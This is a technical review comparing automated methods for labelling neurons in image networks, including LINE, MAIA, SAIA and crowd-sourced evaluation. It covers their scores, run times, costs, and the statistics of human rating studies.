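Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on 100 neurons from each of six networks. They scored the labels by CoSy's AUC and by correlation, with SigLIP making the predictions. The paper gives correlations in units of 0.1, so its 0.47 for LINE is a correlation of 0.047. It also lists 1.11, which would be impossible without this scaling. The last two columns average the paper's results for the four convolutional networks.

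| Method | AUC, all six | Correlation, all six | AUC, convolutional | Correlation, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.83 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC but the second-highest correlation. Its results for the other two networks, both transformers, are unreliable because its code has a bug in how it crops images for transformers. Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that fixing the bug would close the gap with LINE, given the results on convolutional networks. Their doubt is reasonable for AUC, where Describe-and-Dissect trails LINE by 0.12 even on the convolutional networks. But the two methods have level correlation on those networks, so LINE's overall lead in correlation comes entirely from the transformers.

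The rankings probably differ because AUC barely penalises narrow labels, while correlation also covers a neuron's weaker responses. Oikarinen and Weng found that these weaker responses account for most of a neuron's effect.

Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one kind of owl and moderately on most birds sitting on branches. The label "great grey owl" would have an AUC close to 1, because nearly every picture of one would activate the neuron more than a control image. "Perched creatures" would have a lower AUC, because some of its pictures would show lizards or cats, but it could have a higher correlation, because it covers the moderate responses to other birds. LINE searches for the label with the highest mean activation, which favours "great grey owl". Describe-and-Dissect summarises captions and tends to produce broader labels, including "various perched creatures".

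Zaigrajew and colleagues see such labels as a fault and think they arise because cropping gives the captioner confusing images. The correlations suggest that broad labels sometimes describe a neuron's overall behaviour at least as well as narrower ones. The crowd workers also preferred Describe-and-Dissect to CLIP-Dissect, which agrees with the correlation results but not with AUC, though their test couldn't penalise broad labels.

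LINE had a higher correlation than Describe-and-Dissect on both convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, but a lower one on both networks trained on scenes. This may be because LINE starts from ImageNet's class names, most of which are animals and objects, while Describe-and-Dissect uses captions, which can describe a whole scene.

These correlations are all too low to establish which labels are better. At a correlation of 0.05, SigLIP's predictions from a label account for about 0.25% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

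LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect on AUC also depends partly on the word lists. In CoSy's tests, class names were added to CLIP-Dissect's list of common words, which raised its scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them so that each method used its original list. With the class names included, CLIP-Dissect would probably have come closer to LINE.

### Where LINE's time goes

LINE takes 381 to 534 seconds per neuron, depending on the subject model. This is 10 to 14 times as long as Describe-and-Dissect, even though LINE ran on A100 and H100 GPUs, which are much faster than the V100 used for Describe-and-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues give no run times for the methods they compare LINE with. They attribute the differences in run time between subject models to the type of GPU. However, in a separate measurement on H100s, two networks took about 520 seconds per neuron, nearly as long as the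 slowest model took on A100s.

In that measurement, generating images took 88% of the time, or about 456 seconds per neuron for ResNet-50. The language model took 42 seconds and the subject model took two. Loading the models took most of the rest. Even if generating images took no time, LINE would still need about a minute per neuron.

LINE generates 105 pictures per neuron, at about 4.3 seconds each. Describe-and-Dissect generates 50 pictures and does the rest of its work in 38.8 seconds on an older GPU, which leaves less than 0.8 seconds per picture. Its version of Stable Diffusion is earlier and smaller, but the difference is still surprisingly large. The 38.8 seconds may leave out some of the work, or the generator may have used fewer steps per picture.

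LINE could run faster without a new model. It always uses the same random seed for the same concept, so the pictures of "pool table" are identical for every neuron. A user could generate five pictures of each of the 1,000 classes once, in about six hours, and reuse them. This would remove 50 of the 105 pictures for each neuron and save time overall after about 100 neurons. The run times suggest that the researchers didn't do this. They recommend a smaller or faster image generator, or fewer steps.

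LINE also needs a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory to process a single neuron. The researchers processed neurons in batches of 50 for efficiency, and for some models this exceeded the memory of their A100s.

### What the extra steps add

The language model supplied the winning label, in the loop or the summary, for about 25% of neurons. By the timings above, the loop and summary take about 280 seconds per neuron, so on average they use nearly 19 minutes of GPU time for each winning label they produce.

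Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested a version that stops after the starting scoreboard and returns the best class.

| Version | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting classes only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| Full LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |

The loop clearly raises AUC and MAD, the scores closest to what it maximises, but has almost no effect on correlation. On three of the six networks, correlation was higher with the starting classes alone. Some proposals may therefore fit the neuron's strongest responses better but its other responses worse.

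Running the loop for longer has diminishing returns. In a 20-step test on two networks, the best activation rose quickly until step 5 or 6 and steadily until step 15, then levelled off. Each step takes about 26 seconds, so extending the search from 10 steps to 15 would add just over two minutes per neuron. The final summary still supplied the winning label for 4% of neurons in the 20-step test, a larger share than a typical step in the loop did.

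The language model can't fully make up for a poor starting list. When the researchers kept only a random 10% of the ImageNet classes, the language model supplied up to 58% of the winning labels, but average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.91 and MAD from 3.8 to 2.6. This matters most for subject models that respond to things outside ImageNet. In one test, LINE failed to find a good label for a feature related to graduation clothing, and the researchers think this was because no class on the scoreboard was related to it.

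Joining the three highest-scoring concepts on LINE's scoreboard with "and" raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, a much larger gain than the loop produced, and required no further search. INVERT's correlation rose from 0.024 to 0.051 when its labels could combine three concepts, slightly above LINE's correlation with one concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't use combined labels by default because such labels can be hard to read or consist of synonyms. But for a neuron like the one that responds to weightlifting and pool tables, listing both seems more accurate than choosing one.

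### The same image generator in the search and the test

LINE and CoSy both use Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE may find labels that suit this generator's style instead of the neuron. To check, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with FLUX.1, an image generator from another developer, and left CoSy unchanged. AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. Both scores were still well above the other methods' best, 0.84 and 2.74. Correlation, which involves no generated images, stayed about the same. Using the same generator therefore seems to give LINE only a small advantage.

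LINE chooses labels by almost the same test that CoSy uses to score them, and this broader advantage remains with a different generator. A comparison with INVERT gives some idea of how much it matters. According to the paper, INVERT chose from the same ImageNet classes as LINE, but by their AUC on photographs, and its labels scored 0.82 on generated pictures. LINE's starting classes alone scored 0.90, and that gap of 0.08 is larger than the gain from the whole loop. The word lists may have differed, since some of INVERT's labels, such as "public transport", are broader than any ImageNet class. Still, much of LINE's lead over INVERT probably comes from choosing labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the neuron.

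Even the same generator can give different results in the search and the test. For one neuron in ResNet-50, LINE chose the label "organ". Its five pictures activated the neuron strongly, but its AUC in the CoSy test was 0.52, barely better than chance. LINE's second-ranked label, "gong", was CLIP-Dissect's choice and had an AUC of 0.97. Perhaps the generator drew the musical instrument during the search and a body part during the test.

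The loop could use a score other than mean activation on generated pictures, and Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that a target closer to correlation might work better in practice. If SigLIP predicted the activations on a fixed set of photographs, scoring a proposal would take very little computation, and most of LINE's run time would disappear. But the search would lose the main benefit of generated pictures, which is separating things that always appear together in the photographs.

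## An agent that runs its own experiments: MAIA and OpenMAIA

LINE tests every idea by generating five pictures of one concept, so it can't take a picture of a dog on a lawn and change only the dog. An agent is a language model that calls other programs and chooses each step after receiving the results of the last one, which lets it make that kind of edit. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) describe MAIA, which they believe is the first agent for studying neural networks that can process images as well as text.

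### How MAIA works

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a VLM that OpenAI released in 2023. The prompt lists some Python functions and sets a task, such as describing one neuron. GPT-4V writes a short program, a computer runs it, and GPT-4V receives the results and writes another. The run ends when GPT-4V gives a description and a short label. Its programs can

- fetch the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest activations, darkened outside the active region
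- generate pictures from text with Stable Diffusion
- generate a picture and edit it with InstructPix2Pix, a model that changes images according to written instructions
- measure the neuron's peak activation on any picture and show where it occurs
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe pictures or summarise what they have in common
- log results, since later programs can't use anything that isn't in the log.

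The fresh copy receives none of the earlier conversation, so the current hypothesis can't bias its descriptions.

The main thing MAIA can do that LINE can't is edit images. In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse, a combination no ordinary photograph would show. If the activation rises after this edit, the horns are the likely cause, because the rest of the picture stays roughly the same.

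Each program can involve several model calls. One sample program in the prompt generates three pictures of "a dog standing on the grass" and makes an edited copy of each, in which the dog sits, runs or eats. It then measures the neuron's response to all six pictures and asks GPT-4V to describe each one. This takes seven GPT-4V calls, including the one that writes the program.

For feature 3,107, which fires on dog snouts, a run might look like this. The steps are invented, but they use MAIA's functions.

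| Program | New pictures | GPT-4V calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the top 15 photographs and summarise them | 0 | 2 |
| Generate a dog's face on a lawn, a dog's face on a sofa, an empty lawn and a cat on a lawn | 4 | 1 |
| Generate three dogs on grass, replace them with a bear, a fox and a sheep, and describe all six pictures | 6 | 7 |
| Generate a dog from behind, a dog's paw, a close-up of a dog's snout and one of a bear's | 4 | 1 |
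| None: GPT-4V gives the final label | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 12 |

Real runs may well be longer. Eight interpretability researchers who used the same functions to label neurons needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

### Synthetic neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons to test MAIA on cases where the correct label is known. Each neuron combines Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a text description, with SAM, which outlines them. For a "stripes" neuron, the activation is Grounding DINO's confidence that it has detected stripes, and SAM's outline shows where the neuron is active.

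Just over half of the neurons respond to one concept. Others are polysemantic and respond to either of two, such as trains or instruments. The rest are conditional and respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The concepts come from the human descriptions on which MILAN was trained, so any bias should favour MILAN. The researchers checked that the detector could find every concept, so the test covers only things that are easy to name and outline. It leaves out, for example, edge detectors and neurons that respond to the spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle wheels.

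Crowd workers saw the true label and two descriptions and picked the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, the researchers' to MILAN's 83% of the time, and MAIA's to the researchers' 53% of the time.

The researchers described only a quarter of the neurons, or about 21. With ten workers judging each pair, the sampling error on the 53% is about seven percentage points, although the paper reports a margin of 0.1 points. MAIA therefore did about as well as the experts, and there is no good evidence that it did better. The paper also pools the three types of neuron, so these results don't show how often MAIA found both meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

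### Real neurons

The next test used 100 neurons from each of three networks: a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, a transformer trained without labels (DINO), and a version of CLIP's image network. MAIA and MILAN described all 300 neurons, and the experts described a quarter of them.

For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures, making 42 prompts per neuron across the three methods. Another copy of GPT-4 then matched each label with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers generated the pictures and measured the neuron's activations. If a label is good, the neuron should activate strongly on pictures from the best-fitting prompts and weakly on pictures from the worst-fitting ones.

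| Subject model | Pictures | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | matching | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-152 | unrelated | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| DINO | matching | 1.03 | 1.93 | 2.75 |
| DINO | unrelated | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.55 |
| CLIP | matching | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| CLIP | unrelated | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1.89 |

Some of the DINO averages in the paper don't match its results for each layer, so the DINO figures for MAIA and the experts here are recalculated from the layer results. The paper gives the experts an average of 1.97 on matching pictures, about level with MAIA, but the recalculated average is 2.75, well above MAIA's. MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks, matched the experts on CLIP and scored below them on the other two.

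Nearly all of MAIA's gain over MILAN on ResNet-152 comes from the last group of layers, where MAIA averaged 7.10 and MILAN 5.41. In the four earlier groups, their averages differed by at most 0.05. The last group also accounts for about 88% of the gain on CLIP, and a single late layer accounts for about 78% of the gain on DINO. In early layers, MAIA's experiments therefore gave almost no improvement over MILAN, which captions a neuron in less than a second.

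Like MAD, the test doesn't penalise narrow labels. It also averages raw activations, so neurons with large values count for more.

### Better tools and remaining failures

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested MAIA with different tools on the neurons that the experts had labelled. The table gives the mean activation on matching pictures.

| Source of images for MAIA | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
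| ImageNet photographs only | 3.53 | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.56 | 1.98 | 3.62 |
| DALL-E 3 | 4.64 | 1.88 | 4.34 |

The paper's table lists only the image source, so it isn't clear whether MAIA could also fetch top photographs in the last two rows. Generated pictures helped a lot on CLIP but hardly at all on ResNet-152. Switching to DALL-E 3, a better image generator from OpenAI, improved the results on ResNet-152 and CLIP but not on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest that MAIA may be limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them.

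The weaker tools cause mistakes, because when a picture doesn't show what MAIA asked for, the activation it produces can lead MAIA to the wrong label. Stable Diffusion often gives an attribute to the wrong object, and InstructPix2Pix struggles with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. InstructPix2Pix is also bad at removing objects, so MAIA is prompted to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt instead of asking for the bow tie to be removed.

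Confirmation bias is a problem even with good pictures. If one generated picture activates the neuron more than any top photograph, MAIA sometimes stops experimenting. In one case it generated a single underwater scene with a high activation and gave a label that fitted only that scene. LINE similarly tends to follow its highest-scoring idea. Rott Shaham and colleagues say MAIA still needs human supervision to catch such errors and conclusions drawn from too few pictures.

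*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) raises a more basic objection to methods like MAIA, which concentrate on a neuron's strongest responses. If a neuron has no clear function, even those responses may be no more than average activity.

### An agent that checks its own answer

MAIA has no separate test of its final answer. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added one in an agent called SAIA. SAIA looks for things that affect how well a model recognises an object, such as the classroom behind a teacher, but it could test a feature's label in the same way.

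SAIA first runs experiments as MAIA does, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the VLM. When it reaches a conclusion, another copy of Claude writes prompts for two sets of pictures. Both sets show the object, but only one includes the attribute that is supposed to matter. FLUX.1 draws the pictures, and SAIA measures how the subject model scores them. If the two sets don't differ enough, SAIA gets the results back and starts another round of experiments. It usually stops after two to four rounds and never runs more than ten.

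Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers with known biases of 18 types. One detects birds but gives a lower score if the bird isn't on a beach. They compared it with a MAIA-style agent that had the same VLM and tools, with the best of ten independent runs of that agent, and with labels based only on top images.

SAIA's conclusions predicted the classifiers' scores on new pictures better than those of any alternative. SAIA had an advantage because this test closely resembles the one it uses to check itself. But even the best of the ten runs, which the researchers chose by its score on this same test, did worse than SAIA. When GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the true bias, SAIA won a modest 59% to 62% of the comparisons with each alternative on strongly biased classifiers.

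The agents differed more clearly on biases with two parts. Five classifiers required two attributes together, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in 80% of cases and the MAIA-style agent in none. Another five classifiers accepted either attribute, as a polysemantic neuron would. For these, SAIA identified both attributes in 20% of cases and the MAIA-style agent again in none. These percentages are very rough because there were only five classifiers of each kind.

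Li and colleagues think SAIA stops too early on the either-or classifiers. If a detector responds to wooden benches and to benches on beaches, the label "wooden bench" passes the check as long as the comparison pictures show metal benches in a park. An agent would find the second meaning only if it kept searching after the first label had passed.

### OpenMAIA and the cost of a run

MAIA depends on a proprietary VLM, and Rott Shaham and colleagues call the fees and rate limits of proprietary tools prohibitive. They built MAIA so that users could replace its models with open ones. Lopez Camuñas and colleagues did this in OpenMAIA, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. *AnyBottle* (2026) also runs a version of MAIA on local VLMs, which avoids per-token fees but still requires computation.

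Rott Shaham and colleagues don't give a cost or run time per neuron, so the figures below are estimates. The low estimate assumes seven calls to the main VLM, which was the experts' median number of interactions. The high estimate assumes 25, because *AnyBottle* tells its agent to conclude after 25 rounds. In both estimates, one call fetches the 15 top photographs, the last gives the label, and each of the others tests five new pictures.

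The VLM reads the whole conversation again at every call. If the instructions take $S$ tokens, the top photographs $E$ and each later experiment $D$, then $r$ calls read

$$rS+(r-1)E+\frac{(r-1)(r-2)}{2}D$$

tokens in total. The last term grows with the square of the number of calls, so long runs are disproportionately expensive. MAIA's instructions come to roughly 5,000 tokens. With Gemma 3 27B as the VLM, at 256 tokens per image, $E$ is 3,840. Allowing 500 tokens for each program and its text output, $D$ is 1,780.

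| Estimate for one neuron | 7 calls | 25 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated or edited | 25 | 115 |
| Tokens read | 85,000 | 708,000 |
| Operations (trillions) | 4,700 | 38,700 |
| Operations if the server stores earlier work (trillions) | 1,100 | 3,100 |

These totals leave out image generation and any calls for separate descriptions. By the same rule of thumb, labelling a feature from five top images with the same VLM takes 96 trillion operations. A seven-call run takes about 50 times as many, or 11 times as many if the server stores earlier work. Whether the server does this affects the total more than the choice between a 12- and a 27-billion-parameter VLM.

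At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, with no discount for repeated text, the seven-call run would cost 17 cents and the 25-call run $1.42.

Run time depends largely on the image generator. Generating 25 pictures takes 20 seconds to just under two minutes at the previous section's speeds of 0.8 to 4.3 seconds per picture. Writing seven programs of 300 tokens each takes another 70 seconds at 30 tokens a second. A short run would take about two or three minutes, less than LINE's six to nine, because it generates far fewer pictures. A 25-call run could easily take longer than LINE.

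The VLM's context window must also be large enough for the whole conversation. The 25-call run ends with about 50,000 tokens in context, but *AnyBottle* wrote its instructions for VLMs with a limit of 32,000. This is probably why those instructions are compact and recommend only one to three prompts or edits at a time.

SAIA's two to four rounds would cost roughly two to four times as much as one MAIA run, plus the cost of the pictures for its checks. Ten independent runs cost far more and gave worse results, so checking an answer and continuing seems a better use of computation than starting again.

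### Do the experiments find what top images miss?

The best evidence that they do comes from a test in which MAIA had to separate dogs from their backgrounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on generated pictures of four dog breeds, with each breed usually on one kind of background. They changed the pairings in the test pictures, and the network got 73.1% right.

They then ran MAIA on each of the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer to check whether the neuron responded to a breed regardless of the background. MAIA had no pictures with the pairings of breed and background changed, but it could generate images of the same breed in other places. A simple classifier trained on the 22 neurons MAIA kept got 83.7% right, compared with 77.9% for all 50 and 75.7% for 22 neurons that a statistical method selected using the same photographs.

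The agent isn't always the cheapest option. When the statistical method was given 320 pictures with balanced backgrounds, its 22 neurons reached 86.5% accuracy. The test also suited MAIA's tools, since the dog pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and MAIA generated its own with version 1.5.

The evidence from vision that agents can find several meanings in one neuron is poor, as the either-or classifiers show. Research on language models is more encouraging. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron and revises each explanation according to the neuron's activations. On three language models, its explanations had higher correlation scores than labels written in a single pass. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing hypotheses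 and tests them against one another, which should make it less likely to settle on the first idea that works.

But running experiments doesn't guarantee better labels. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne looked at explanations of language-model features written by Delphi, a standard labelling program, and found that 38% failed. They built an agent with tools to fix these failures, but it scored no better than Delphi. They couldn't tell whether the agent was too weak or the scores had reached a ceiling. If the scores had reached a ceiling, the usual measures may miss some of what agents find.

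Agents are also less predictable than fixed methods. CLIP-Dissect gives the same label whenever it processes the same activations, but an agent's VLM may write a different first program on each run, and every later step depends on that program's result. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report how often two runs on the same neuron agree. If they often disagree, a single run is weak evidence for its label, and repeating it to check doubles the cost.

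*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that labels SAE features in language models, saves successful revisions as "skills" and reuses them on later features. This could save steps when many features fail in the same way, but a feature's label may then depend on which features the agent labelled before it.

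## Which labels people judge best, and what it costs to ask them

Describe-and-Dissect, LINE and MAIA take far more computation than CLIP-Dissect, and automatic scores give conflicting results on whether they produce better labels. Human judgement could help settle this, but most earlier studies showed raters only the photographs that activate a neuron most.

Asking raters whether a label fits the photographs that most activate a feature doesn't show when the label is too narrow. Suppose the top ten photographs all show pugs, but the feature also fires a little less strongly on the snouts of other breeds. Raters would accept "pug snout" for all ten. Explainers that work from the same photographs tend to make this mistake more than any other.

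Generated pictures rarely reveal that a label is too narrow, so a fair test has to include photographs from the whole range of activations.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used crowd workers to test labels in *Beyond Top Activations*. They scored each label by the correlation between the neuron's activations on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and people's judgements of whether the label fits each photograph. Each judgement costs $0.004, so having three people judge every photograph would cost $600 per label. They reduced the cost by choosing the photographs carefully and correcting for raters' mistakes.

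### Choosing the photographs

The correlation is the average of $\bar a_i\bar c_i$, where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ are the activation and the judgement for photograph $i$, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. Most photographs contribute almost nothing to this average. Importance sampling picks the influential ones more often and then gives them less weight to compensate:

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\bar a_i\,\bar c_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

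Here $S$ is the sample of $n$ photographs, $q_i$ is the probability of drawing photograph $i$, and $p_i=1/N$ is what that probability would be if all $N$ photographs were equally likely. The estimate varies least when $q_i$ is proportional to the size of $\bar a_i\bar c_i$. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ before the study, so the researchers substitute SigLIP's guess:

$$q_i=0.8\,q_i^{\mathrm{SigLIP}}+0.2\,p_i$$

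The second term gives every photograph some chance of being selected. It also keeps the weight $p_i/q_i$ from exceeding 5, which limits the effect of SigLIP's errors.

In the earlier set of 1,000 photographs, 40 show a dog, and feature 3,107 is active on the 20 with a visible snout. The true correlation for the label "dog" is 0.70. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that SigLIP's predictions are correct.

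| Photographs | Number | Product | Chance that a draw picks one | Weight | Product × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, snout visible | 20 | 34.3 | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.905 |
| Dog, snout hidden | 20 | −0.70 | 1.9% | 1.03 | −0.722 |
| No dog | 960 | 0.029 | 22.3% | 4.31 | 0.126 |

A typical sample of 50 has 38 photographs of the first kind, one of the second and 11 of the third. The estimate is (38 × 0.905 − 0.722 + 11 × 0.126)/50, or 0.70.

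An ordinary random sample of 50 would include one visible snout on average, but more than a third of such samples would include none. The estimate would be about 0.01 with no snouts and 1.38 with two, which is impossible for a correlation. (These figures use the true means and standard deviations, which a real study also has to estimate.)

In the researchers' tests, importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about a thirteenth of the photographs, but the gain depends heavily on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports errors for 2,048 neurons with 180 photographs each. For the half whose concepts SigLIP recognises almost perfectly, importance sampling cut the average relative error in the correlation from 68% to 9%. For the tenth whose concepts SigLIP recognises little better than chance, where human judgement is most needed, the error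 only fell from 27.1% to 26.8%.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time in a trial on ImageNet classes, where the researchers knew the right answers. For rare concepts, this error rate is enough to give even a perfect label a low score. With three raters per photograph, a majority vote would be wrong 13% of the time. Among the 1,000 photographs, it would correctly mark about 17 of the 20 snouts, but also about 132 photographs without one. The perfect label "dog snout" would then have a correlation of 0.29 instead of 1.

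The researchers therefore replace the vote with a probability. If $v$ of $m$ raters answer yes, each rater errs with probability $\eta$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the concept is present before anyone answers, Bayes' rule gives

$$c=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^v\eta^{m-v}}{\pi(1-\eta)^v\eta^{m-v}+(1-\pi)\eta^v(1-\eta)^{m-v}}$$

They set $\pi$ either to 5% for every photograph or to an estimate from SigLIP. The table shows the results for three raters, using 60% as an example of a SigLIP estimate.

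| Yes answers | Majority vote | $\pi$ = 5% | $\pi$ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

If the concept is rare, a majority of two yes answers out of three is more likely to be wrong than right. With $\pi$ at 5%, the correlation for "dog snout" rises from 0.29 to about 0.45. That is still far below 1, so low scores in a study like this are partly due to the raters.

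The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently and equally often on every photograph, which is unlikely. A version that allowed some photographs to be harder than others did slightly worse. The Bayesian method cut the number of ratings needed per photograph by about two thirds.

### The price of a study

Together, the two techniques make a study about 40 times cheaper. The researchers compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks, for a total of 1,000 labels. Three people judged 180 photographs for each label, which cost $2.16 per label, or $2,160 in total. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

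The first version of the paper, presented at a 2025 workshop as *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reported a fall in cost from about $108,000 to $720. The current figure of $2,160 comes from the version published in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The first version used two raters and 90 photographs per label, so it needed only a third as many ratings as the current one.

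The estimated saving also fell, from 150 times to about 40 times. The expected error when SigLIP supplied $\pi$ was about 12% in the first version and is about 20% in the current one, even though the current one uses three times as many ratings. The early estimates seem to have been too optimistic.

Even at the lower price, having people judge one label for each of the 7,690 live features in the Gemma 3 SAE would cost about $16,600. Raters earned $0.05 for each task of 15 photographs, or roughly $12 an hour, and the platform charged another $0.01 per task.

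SigLIP can also score labels alone. In the trial on ImageNet classes, it was as accurate as about 800 human ratings per label, or about 100 human ratings combined with SigLIP. The researchers recommend SigLIP alone for budgets of fewer than 100 ratings per label, people and SigLIP together for 100 to 1,000, and people alone above that. But SigLIP recognises most ImageNet classes well, so human ratings of unusual labels may be worth paying for at smaller budgets.

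### The ranking

The neurons came from late layers of ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. Linear Explanations normally predicts a neuron's activation from several weighted concepts, but here it could use only one. The table gives the mean correlation for each method. "People only" means that $\pi$ was 5% for every photograph.

| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ViT-B/16, people only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
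|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations scored highest in every column, although it picks a concept from a fixed list instead of generating text. With SigLIP, it averaged 0.213 over the two networks, ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 0.146 and INVERT at 0.132. The two methods that use large language models scored lowest, with MAIA at 0.113 and Describe-and-Dissect at 0.104.

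The researchers attribute this to two problems with MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect. Their labels are often too specific because both methods concentrate on the strongest responses, and the quality of their labels varies more. MAIA sometimes gave the best label, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one ResNet-50 neuron. For other neurons it answered "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't match to a photograph.

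All the scores are low. Some of the ResNet-50 neurons are polysemantic, including one that fires on both trains and invertebrates, and no single concept can describe them well. But several ViT-B/16 neurons had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on mountain goats and ibex. The raters also agreed poorly with one another, scoring 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers agreed more closely, scoring 0.77, when they rated photographs from the earlier trial.

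### Does the score favour Linear Explanations?

Linear Explanations chose its concepts with SigLIP, and a smaller SigLIP model estimated $\pi$. If the two models make the same mistakes, labels that share those mistakes will get higher scores. Linear Explanations scored 45% higher than CLIP-Dissect on average with SigLIP's estimates, but only 17% higher with human judgements alone. The 17% lead isn't statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43).

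The ratings from people alone are also noisier, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 gave almost the same results, but SigLIP 2 is too closely related to SigLIP to be an independent check. The evidence for Linear Explanations' lead over MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect is stronger, because the lead is significant on both networks even with ratings from people alone.

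A version of Linear Explanations that learns from human annotations instead of SigLIP would have made a fairer test. The researchers included it in the automatic comparison they used to choose the five methods, but not in the human study. It scored 0.270 on ViT-B/16, well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.185, but 0.179 on ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.190. The comparison used SigLIP to score the labels, so the ViT-B/16 result, unlike the ResNet-50 result, suggests that Linear Explanations can have an advantage without using SigLIP to choose its labels.

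The correlation score also favours Linear Explanations, the only one of the five methods designed to predict activations over the whole range. This advantage is fair if a label is meant to predict the neuron's behaviour on any image, but less so if weak activations are mostly noise. In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that only the strongest activations of concept vectors, which are directions chosen to represent known concepts, give reliable signals. If this also holds for neurons, a label that covers only the strongest responses may be more accurate than its correlation suggests. However, Oikarinen and Weng found that weaker activations account for most of a neuron's effect, so they matter even if they are hard to describe.

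The same winner came first in a more practical test, but by a smaller margin. The researchers used ResNet-50 and three other image collections to repeat Bai and colleagues' test of whether labels can identify neurons that detect a given class.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
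| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

The numbers are average AUCs. This test doesn't rely on raters or on SigLIP to assess photographs, so it is separate evidence for the ranking. But its targets are short class names, which suit methods that choose labels from a list.

### Old explainers and missing methods

All five methods date from 2022 to 2024. MAIA used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the same summer. After MAIA's first run, about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the 100 ViT-B/16 neurons had no description because GPT-4o hadn't finished the task. The researchers tried three open VLMs in place of GPT-4o, but none could write working programs.

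A newer VLM would probably fail less often, which could raise MAIA's average. It wouldn't necessarily write broader labels, because MAIA would still start from the top photographs and look for strong responses.

The study doesn't include LINE, steering, the hybrid of steering and top images, or Contrastive Semantic Projection. It also leaves out the simplest use of a VLM, showing it the top images and asking what they have in common. It therefore shows only that one list-based method beat two older systems built on language models, not that list-based methods beat current VLMs.

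The ranking of the older methods isn't settled either. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who calculated the score differently, found a higher correlation for Describe-and-Dissect than for CLIP-Dissect.

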